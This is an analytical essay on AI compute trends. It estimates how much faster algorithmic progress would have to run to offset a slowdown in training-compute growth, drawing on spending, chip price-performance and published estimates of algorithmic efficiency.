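# How much faster AI research must go to offset slower growth in computing power

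## What effective compute is and why its growth may slow

Developers make AI systems more capable mainly by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of that power. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute at the frontier has been growing four- or fivefold a year, mostly because companies have spent more on it every year. Spending can't keep growing that fast indefinitely. Once it levels off, training compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, roughly 1.4-fold a year. AI will then keep improving at its old pace only if methods improve faster than they have so far.

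CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that better hardware and more efficient algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in computing power. Whether that is right depends on how much faster algorithms would have to improve, which can be calculated, and on whether researchers (or AI systems doing research) can improve them that fast.

### Better algorithms as extra compute

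Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. If a developer needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year to train a model that passes some exam, and needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year to train one that does equally well, algorithmic progress was 3x. Despite its name, the term covers better data and software as well as better methods. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, points out in its newsletter that better training data also reduces the compute needed, and may well account for most of the gains.

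Capability can be plotted against training compute on a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten. Models of one kind, trained at several sizes, fall roughly on a rising line. If someone finds a better way to filter the training data, each level of capability takes less compute to reach, so the line moves to the left. If the new method needs a third of the compute at every size, the new line runs parallel to the old one. The horizontal gap between the lines shows how much less compute the same capability takes, and the vertical gap shows how much capability the same compute adds. A developer who uses as much compute as before gets a model as good as the old methods would have produced with three times the compute.

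Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional compute. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses methods three times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The concept of effective compute goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Hernandez and Brown, who were then at OpenAI. They counted how many operations later designs needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to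 get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, credits the term to 2024 work by Aschenbrenner, but the 2020 paper already uses both the term and this calculation.

To explain what the product means, Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the capabilities of 2018. Effective compute measures how much more computing that would take. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. One reason for caution is that the 25 comes from image classification, while the 300,000 comes from the largest training runs of any kind, including those for systems that play games. They guessed that 25 is too low, because it leaves out the ideas that first made a capability possible.

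The lines also need not be parallel. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When the gap widens with scale like this, there is no single efficiency gain to multiply compute by, and some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is the growing benefit of running an old idea at larger scale. That benefit would grow more slowly if compute did. Both runs are tiny by current standards, so extrapolating the pattern to frontier models is a stretch. Still, the simple calculation depends on parallel lines, which are an unproven assumption.

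### Factors multiply and rates add

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. Questions about speed are easier to work through using growth rates, the natural logarithms of these yearly growth factors, because rates can be added instead of multiplied. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, which add up to about 2.5, the logarithm of 12. On these numbers, compute supplies a little over half of the growth and algorithms supply the rest.

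Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress squares the yearly growth factor. If the normal gain is 3x a year, doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain becomes 9x (3 × 3), not 6x.

If growth in training compute slows from 4x to 1.4x a year, its continuous growth rate falls by about three quarters, from 1.39 to 0.34 per year. Comparing the multipliers directly is misleading here too, because it suggests a loss of only about two thirds. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 20 months at the higher rate and nearly seven years at the lower one.

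### Why most of the growth in compute depends on spending

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it times hardware price-performance, which is the compute each dollar buys. The growth factor of training compute is therefore the growth factor of spending times that of price-performance.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, separated the growth due to spending from the growth due to cheaper computing by comparing two training systems. A 2024 system of 100,000 H100 chips cost $4–5 billion to build. Its 2026 successor in Abilene, with 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, costs $22–28 billion. Cost rises about 2.35x a year and computing per dollar about 1.4x, which multiply to roughly 3.3x. (Measured from 2022 instead, the size of training systems grows 3.55x a year.) The current figures on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page are higher. Training costs grow 3.5x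 a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x, which multiply to about the 5x a year that Epoch reports for training compute. On a log scale, rising spending accounts for around 70 per cent of the growth on Nesov's figures and around three quarters on Epoch's.

Price-performance can keep improving when budgets stop growing, since a company that spends the same amount every year still gets newer chips. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement at about 1.5x a year over six decades. The rate varies, though. Epoch AI measured the performance per constant dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023, and found that it barely improved until mid-2024, then nearly doubled every year as Blackwell chips took over the market. A company on a flat budget would get its 1.4x a year as an average over chip generations, with much larger gains in some years than in others.

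Growth in spending will be harder to sustain. Nesov calculates that if the cost of a training system keeps rising 2.35x a year, it will reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks the first figure is borderline plausible, but the second probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If funding stayed flat, training systems would grow only 1.4x a year. The roughly 2,000-fold growth projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years to repeat.

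One commenter on Nesov's post objected that chip prices include large profit margins, which should collapse once buyers stop spending more each year, so a dollar would buy more than the trend implies. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60 per cent of the cost of a training system. Removing them entirely would save under three years out of the 22. That seems right to me over the long run, but a one-off fall in prices could still make the first few years of a slowdown much milder.

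Spending growth could slow even if money doesn't run out. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI argues that investors who are unsure of their returns will scale up in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. These steps take longer as they get larger. A developer can rent a few chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between a project's start and its release, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. On this account, growth slows gradually. Epoch concedes that builders can sometimes beat the usual schedule (xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days). In late 2025 it also thought developers could keep training compute growing at 5x for another year or two by giving training a larger share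 of their chips.

Growth from that sort of reallocation eventually runs out, and so does growth from longer training runs. By another Epoch AI estimate, longer runs have contributed about a third of total scaling since 2018. They belong on the spending side of the split because they use more chip time and so cost more, but no company can keep lengthening its runs every year and still release models.

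The slowdown may not happen on schedule. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect the 5x annual growth in training compute to slow substantially without continued investment, which would leave capability gains more dependent on algorithms. They treat it as unknown whether the investment will continue, but so far it has. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page put the growth of compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5x a year. That is well down from roughly 6x in 2023, but the signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant. There is a fairly well-argued forecast that spending will level off around the end of this decade, but it has not done so yet.

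### Which trend, and what counts as keeping it

The trend at issue is the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. This is different from the growth of a company's total computing power, which is also used for experiments and serving customers. OpenAI's total grew around 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, but it could keep growing while the company's largest training run stayed the same size, or the reverse. Effective compute is also distinct from capability. If the lines in the picture are parallel, equal effective compute means equal capability, so keeping one on trend keeps the other on trend. Otherwise, effective compute is only a proxy for capability.

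The relevant period starts in the first year that training compute grows more slowly than before, and lasts as long as the slower growth does. Keeping the trend means that effective compute grows in each of those years by the same factor as before the slowdown, 12x in the example above. Suppose compute growth falls to 1.4x a year and algorithms keep improving at 3x for one year before they speed up. Effective compute grows 4.2x that year, and ends the year at 35% of its level on the old trend. If algorithms then improve fast enough to restore growth of 12x a year, the gap stops widening but doesn't close. To close it, algorithms would have to improve even faster.

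If growth in training compute slows from 4x to 1.4x a year, and algorithms ordinarily improve 3x a year, algorithmic progress has to run about twice as fast as usual to offset the slowdown. This required multiplier changes under other plausible inputs. It is higher if compute was growing faster than 4x before the slowdown, because there is more growth to replace. It is lower if algorithms ordinarily improve faster than 3x, because each extra year's worth of research then replaces more of the missing compute.

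The bigger reason to doubt the figure of two is that it may be too low whatever the inputs. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need compute. Epoch AI expects a compute slowdown to mean fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithms harder to discover. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon, which is the length of task AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. In that model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon, so algorithms can't keep improving at their old rate while compute slows. If research works this way, ordinary progress will fall below 3x just when it needs to rise, and any speedup in research will have to make up for the lost experiments before it can replace any of the lost training compute.

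## Choosing the growth rates of compute before and after the slowdown

The calculation starts from the growth rates of training compute before and after the slowdown. The earlier rate is known fairly well from measurements, at least up to the middle of 2025. The later rate is a forecast, and most of the disagreement is about how far and how suddenly growth in spending will fall.

### The trend before the slowdown

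Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year is for frontier language models since 2020, and has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4x to 6x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds growth of 4.1x a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models of all kinds, and attributes it mainly to larger supercomputers.

These figures describe single training runs, not a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and Epoch thinks most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Final training runs used a minority of the total.

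The growth rate of 5x a year really describes 2020 to 2025, because evidence on individual runs is thin after early 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There are no comparable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. On a 5x trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that the new data centre in Abilene could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run that size was within reach of the planned hardware, but there is no public information on whether anyone did one.

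Some researchers think growth had already dropped below that. One reason is that part of the 5x came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been lengthening by about 1.4x a year. At that pace, frontier runs would last a full year by around 2029 (90 per cent interval 2026 to 2036). Developers have good reasons to keep runs much shorter than that. In Sevilla and Edelman's 2025 podcast for Epoch, Edelman points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who waits can do the same training in less time. A very long run also delays turning the model into a product. She thinks three to six months is reasonable, and that without the lengthening, training compute would grow 2.5x to 3x a year.

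*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a similar guess of 3.5x, based on 2.6x growth in spending and 1.35x growth in computation per dollar. It also notes that in May 2025 only Grok 3 was clearly on the old trend. Other companies hadn't kept any model in service that used much more compute than GPT-4.

These lower numbers are estimates of future growth, whereas the "before" figure should be the growth that actually happened, which means 4x or 5x. AI progress up to 2025 benefited from longer runs as well as from more chips. If runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows, and better algorithms have to make up for it just as they would for a cut in spending. Of the two figures, 4x is the more cautious choice, at the bottom of Epoch's interval and close to the average since 2010.

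### Where the figure of 1.4x comes from

*Slowdown After 2028* derives its growth rate from hardware. In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100 chips, which could together perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nesov expected the Abilene system of 2026 to perform about 1.1 × 10²¹. By his count, that is a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x a year.

Next he calculates that the 2024 systems cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ operations a second, including chips, buildings and networking. The 2026 systems cost about $55,000 for 2.5 times as much computing power, or $22,000 per 10¹⁵. The price halved in two years, so price-performance improved 1.42x a year. Multiplying this by the 2.35x yearly rise in the cost of a system gives slightly less than 3.55x, because both figures cover only the second half of the period and systems grew faster between 2022 and 2024.

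Nesov assumes that a run always lasts three and a half months, so his 3.55x leaves out growth from longer runs. Multiplying it by Epoch's 1.4x for that growth gives almost exactly 5x. The agreement is partly luck, because the inputs are rough, but it suggests that the two estimates describe the same trend.

With flat spending, only the 1.4x is left.

The commenter who objected to Nesov's forecast over profit margins preferred to count chips instead of dollars. On this approach, training compute is the computing power per square millimetre of chip, times the area of chips the world produces, times the share of them used in one training run, times the length of the run. For the next three years, the commenter expected growth of 1.35x in computing power per square millimetre, 1.65x in chip area and 1.5x in the share used, or about 3.4x in all, which is close to Nesov's figure for the same years.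 Once a single run can't take a larger share of the world's chips, that share stops growing. The commenter then expected chip production to grow 1.3x a year and hardware to improve 1.2x, which gives 1.56x a year, compared with Nesov's 1.4x.

The commenter suspected that shrinking margins explained part of the difference. Nesov used a breakdown of system costs to estimate that avoidable margins make up at most about 60 per cent of the total. The server accounts for $33,800 of the roughly $49,000 cost per H100, so even if 90 per cent of the server's price were profit, removing it would cut the total by only 62 per cent. He added that Google, which designs its own chips, has already made most of this saving.

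A one-off saving can't explain a permanent difference in growth. A simpler explanation is that his 1.4x is for constant spending. If spending rose even 1.1x a year, a modest rate for an expanding industry, compute would grow 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54x a year, nearly the commenter's figure. So 1.4x is the growth from hardware progress alone, and growth over a couple of decades is likely to be somewhat faster.

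### Whether price-performance still improves at that rate

Older work by Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of chips used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, which is growth of 1.40x a year. For graphics chips in general, it doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33x a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

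The current estimate of 1.49x a year is higher but uncertain. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.36x to 1.66x, and Epoch AI fitted the trend to only twelve quarters, which included one big change of chip generation. Chips bought in 2024 were 23 per cent better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91 per cent better value than those bought in 2024. The estimate also leaves out servers, networking and buildings, whose costs may not fall as fast. Nesov's figures include those costs and give 1.42x, so 1.4x still seems a fair central value.

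Neither estimate relies on lower-precision arithmetic. Chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further. Nesov compares chips at the same precision, and Epoch weights each operation by its number of bits. Reaching the limit on precision therefore isn't a reason to lower the 1.4x figure, though it does remove one way growth could exceed it.

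Epoch's price data stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the current shortages. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production now limits new computing capacity more than electrical power does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, has run its 3-nanometre production lines at or above their planned capacity since late 2025. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent during 2025. Renting an H100 cost more in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, although newer chips should have made it much cheaper.

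Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the hourly price of renting AI chips has risen about 30 per cent this year. A company renting chips at that price gets nearly a quarter less compute for its money than at the end of 2025, whereas on the usual trend it would get more. There is no series of purchase prices for 2026 yet to show whether they have risen as much.

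The shortages probably don't change the long-run figure much. Chips are expensive because demand has outgrown supply, and the shortages would ease if spending levelled off. Prices would then fall, and compute per dollar would improve faster than 1.4x for a year or two.

Supply could instead hold back compute first, while companies are still willing to spend more. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for logic chips, but getting more high-bandwidth memory is harder. Manufacturers can convert ordinary memory lines to make it, but CNAS notes that it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, and AI already accounts for most of the demand for ordinary memory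 too. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. TSMC's chief executive expects his company's supply to catch up with demand in 2027.

### How gradual the slowdown would be

A drop straight from 4x to 1.4x is the simplest thing to calculate, but growth is more likely to come down in stages.

Epoch AI argues that larger projects take longer to finish. It estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips, and two to three years to build a data centre costing $10–30 billion.

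The same essay values OpenAI's compute in 2025 at a little over $15 billion, growing 2.2x a year. If lead times push the trillion-dollar mark back from 2030 to 2035, average growth in dollars falls to about 1.5x a year. The amount of compute each dollar buys grows 1.4x a year, so compute would grow about 2.1x a year on average, faster at first and more slowly later. The weak point is the assumption that each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch treats eight months as its central figure and four as plausible, which would make the slowdown much milder.

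Compute for the largest training runs can grow faster than a company's total compute for a while, because those runs use only part of the total. If OpenAI used all of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to train one model for three and a half months, at the 40 per cent utilisation Nesov assumes, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, or twelve times the compute of Grok 4. Training compute growing at 5x a year would take about a year and a half to increase twelvefold, which fits Epoch's estimate that reallocation could keep it on trend for another year or two. In practice, OpenAI has to keep serving customers and running experiments, so it could scale up training by less than this, but its total compute is also still growing.

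AI companies can also grow their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, worldwide spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 by Epoch's estimate.

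If spending goes flat, growth in compute falls to 1.4x only gradually, because new chips add to the old ones. Suppose a company's purchases of compute have been growing 3.3x a year, its budget then stops rising, and each year's budget buys 1.4x more compute than the last. If the company keeps all its old chips running, its total compute still doubles in the first flat year, then grows about 1.7x in the second and under 1.6x in the third. Training runs could grow in a similar way if they can use several generations of chips spread over several sites.

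### What spending in 2026 suggests

Capital spending shows no sign of levelling off yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. The four companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago, so spending has grown about 1.7x a year. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains that part of this spending pays for capacity that opens later. Compute should therefore keep growing for some time after the spending stops rising.

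AI developers' budgets are growing faster. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. At the usual improvement in price-performance, that would buy about 4.2x as much compute, though this year's higher prices will reduce that. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12, power would grow 2.5x a year. Chips do about 1.4x as much computing per watt each year, so compute would grow 3.5x a year, which would mean OpenAI's plans already include a mild slowdown.

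Companies are finding it harder to fund this spending. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) reports that Amazon burned $7.6 billion of cash in the third quarter, after generating $14.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Amazon still says it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash flow would cover. If the estimate covers the same four companies, even that upper figure means growth of about 1.6x, slower than this year's.

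These numbers make the first half of Nesov's forecast look more plausible than when he wrote it. He called a $140 billion training system in 2028 borderline plausible, and Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion this year. His 2030 figure of $770 billion for a single training system still looks out of reach, since it exceeds the total that all four companies plan to spend in 2026. Redwood Research also expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, and expected this to affect AI progress two or three years later.

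Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues instead that scaling will probably continue to 2030, with training clusters costing over $100 billion and runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, because AI revenues would justify the investment if they kept growing at their recent pace. That may well be right, but 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 is only 200 times the compute of Grok 4, or growth of roughly 3x a year, which is still well below the 5x trend.

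### Three cases for growth after the slowdown

Three values for growth after the slowdown cover most of this range.

| | Growth factor per year | Growth rate | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, lower figure | 4x | 1.39 | 1.7 years |
| Before, higher figure | 5x | 1.61 | 1.4 years |
| After, spending still rising slowly | 2x | 0.69 | 3.3 years |
| After, flat spending | 1.4x | 0.34 | 6.8 years |
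| After, no growth | 1x | 0 | never |

In the standard case, compute grows 1.4x because hardware keeps improving while the largest training systems stop getting more expensive. Growth of 2x fits the first years of a slowdown, when companies are still adding to their stock of chips, or a longer period in which lead times slow the growth in spending but don't stop it.

Zero growth is the least likely of the three to last. It could happen for a year or two if a shortage pushed up chip prices as fast as hardware improved, or if companies needed their new chips to serve customers. CNAS lists training smaller models as one way a company can cope with a compute shortage. Over a longer period, flat chip sales might also slow hardware improvement, since chip designers fund their research from sales.

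## Choosing the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress

The remaining input is the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast methods improve when AI isn't speeding up the research. This rate affects the answer more than either rate of compute growth does, because it is far less certain. Compute grew 4x or 5x a year before any slowdown, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for algorithmic progress. Over five years, progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 240-fold at the low end of that range and nearly 800-million-fold at the high end.

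Much of this range comes from researchers measuring different things, and only some of those things belong in the calculation.

### Estimates from training compute

The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to compare how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Researchers call the prediction error the loss.

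They started with a formula in which the loss is A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and looked for the factors that best fit the data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7x gain in efficiency a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x and cites a 2024 study, so its range is probably this interval rounded, rather than separate evidence.

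The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best-fitting versions of their model, the central estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 1.6x and 256x a year. Ho has since conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this way of modelling progress assumes all developers are equally good at any given date. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

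The figure also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on tests instead, which captures some of the gains from post-training. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

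C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

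This result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x. The range is 1x to 50x after also including the uncertainty within each generation. The central estimate rises to 9x if it is based on the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

The 6x may also be an average of a slow period and a fast one. The same paper finds that frontier capability rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though the best-fitting date for the change is a few months before the first reasoning model came out. Their figures imply that compute grew about 4.5x a year among these frontier models. If it grew at that pace throughout,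 algorithmic progress was only about 1.8x a year before the change and 13x after it. This is a rough calculation, and the change may not be real. When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 per cent of the time. Even so, it isn't clear that the annual rate of algorithmic progress held at 6x for years.

Epoch AI also offers a simpler check, which compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. When post-training is counted in full, Ho's best guess is around 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. There is too little public data on post-training compute to test that guess.

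In May 2025, a forecaster updating the timelines behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, combined evidence of this kind into one estimate. Comparisons at fixed performance gave roughly 2.5x to 3.5x a year for text prediction and general knowledge, but more than 10x for maths and coding. The forecaster gave general skills most of the weight and settled on about 4x. To allow for algorithms whose benefit grows with scale, the forecaster then raised the exponential growth rate by a third, which brought the estimate to 6.3x. The forecaster was highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment, and without it the estimate is much closer to 3x than to 10x.

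### Estimates from the price of running models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) also arrive at about 3x a year, but for the cost of running models instead of training them. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science, maths and programming fell 5x to 10x a year.

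Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, and part from competition between providers. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can run and which should therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. Rates varied widely around the average. On the science test, before these corrections, prices fell 31x a year for the best-scoring group of models and only 1.7x for the worst.

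The agreement with the 3x for training is mostly a coincidence. Developers can make a given level of skill cheaper to run without making a frontier model cheaper to train, mainly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, argues that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. That seems plausible, since each new frontier model gives developers better outputs for training their small ones.

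Running costs are the right measure for some questions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips, which depends on how cheaply they run. Tadepalli pools the price-based estimate with three training-based estimates to get a growth rate of 0.92 a year, or 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. This is the most recent summary of the evidence, but it gives most weight to running costs, which a slowdown in training compute doesn't directly affect.

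### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released from 2023 to 2025 with an index of their test scores. For each of several levels on the index, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell. The median across levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. Overall, MIRI expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

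Many of these trends rest on a handful of models, and some of the results are absurd. Epoch AI points out that the trend at one capability level is 30,000x a year. Comparing two individual models can give an even less plausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. More likely, Grok 4 used more compute than it needed.

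Even a perfect measurement of this kind would capture catch-up progress rather than frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods get from the largest training runs. A developer who is catching up has three advantages that a developer at the frontier lacks: it knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how a competitor achieved it, and can often train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match.

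Distillation shows how large the difference can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. But nobody could have made DistilBERT without training BERT first. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation may let a much smaller run match it but, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't let another run of 10²⁵ FLOP surpass it.

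The calculation should therefore use the rate of frontier progress, because it concerns the largest training runs. Distillation can spread the best existing capabilities to cheaper models, but it can't supply the capabilities of a larger model that nobody trained. Catch-up progress is the right measure for *The Closing Window*, because a government that limits training compute has to know when a small, unmonitored cluster will be enough to build something dangerous. The two kinds of progress overlap somewhat, since developers also use existing models to write training data for more capable ones.

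The ordinary rate should include post-training, because what matters is how capable the finished model is. Including it should raise the rate above the 2.7x for pre-training, but it is hard to know by how much. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some maths and science tests. If reasoning was a one-off discovery, averaging that gain over several years raises the ordinary rate by much less than reasoning raised the rate in 2024 and 2025. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, so test scores somewhat exaggerate progress.

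The ordinary rate of algorithmic progress should exclude improvements that already count as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this objection to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Suppose a company gets 60 per cent of the theoretical speed out of its chips, buys many more, and finds that the larger system manages only 40 per cent. When its engineers bring it back up to 60 per cent, they make training 1.5 times as efficient. But anyone who measures the growth of compute by counting chips has already assumed that the new ones work as well as the old, so multiplying by 1.5 counts the same gain twice. The essay can't show how much of Amodei's figure comes from such double counting, and Amodei has much better data, but the risk applies to any estimate that a company makes from its own engineering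 gains.

### When the baseline already includes help from AI

The ordinary rate should describe research without AI assistance, because a research speed-up compares progress with AI to progress without it. If AI was already helping during the years researchers measured, their estimate of the ordinary rate is too high, which makes the required multiplier too low.

For example, suppose methods would improve 3x a year without AI, and AI assistance raises the growth rate by half, so the measured gain is 5.2x a year. If compute growth slows from 4x to 1.4x a year, methods must improve by an extra 2.9x a year to compensate. At the ordinary rate of 3x, that is nearly one additional year of progress each year, so the required multiplier is just under two. Someone who mistakes 5.2x for the ordinary rate will count it as only about 0.64 of a year and conclude that a multiplier of 1.6 is enough.

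But that 1.6 is relative to a pace that AI has already raised by half. Compared with research without AI, methods would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast to keep the measured trend going. If AI made research only twice as fast as it would be without AI, progress would fall behind the trend, although a doubling would look like more than enough if it were mistakenly compared with the 1.6.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues mostly avoids this problem, because its data end in 2023. They also compared progress before and after several dates from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of a large acceleration, although a small one might not have shown up in their data. The estimates that run to 2025 are more likely to have the problem. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years. The ordinary rate should include any speedup from human ideas, such as reasoning models, but not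 from AI assistance, and the trend alone doesn't show which was the cause.

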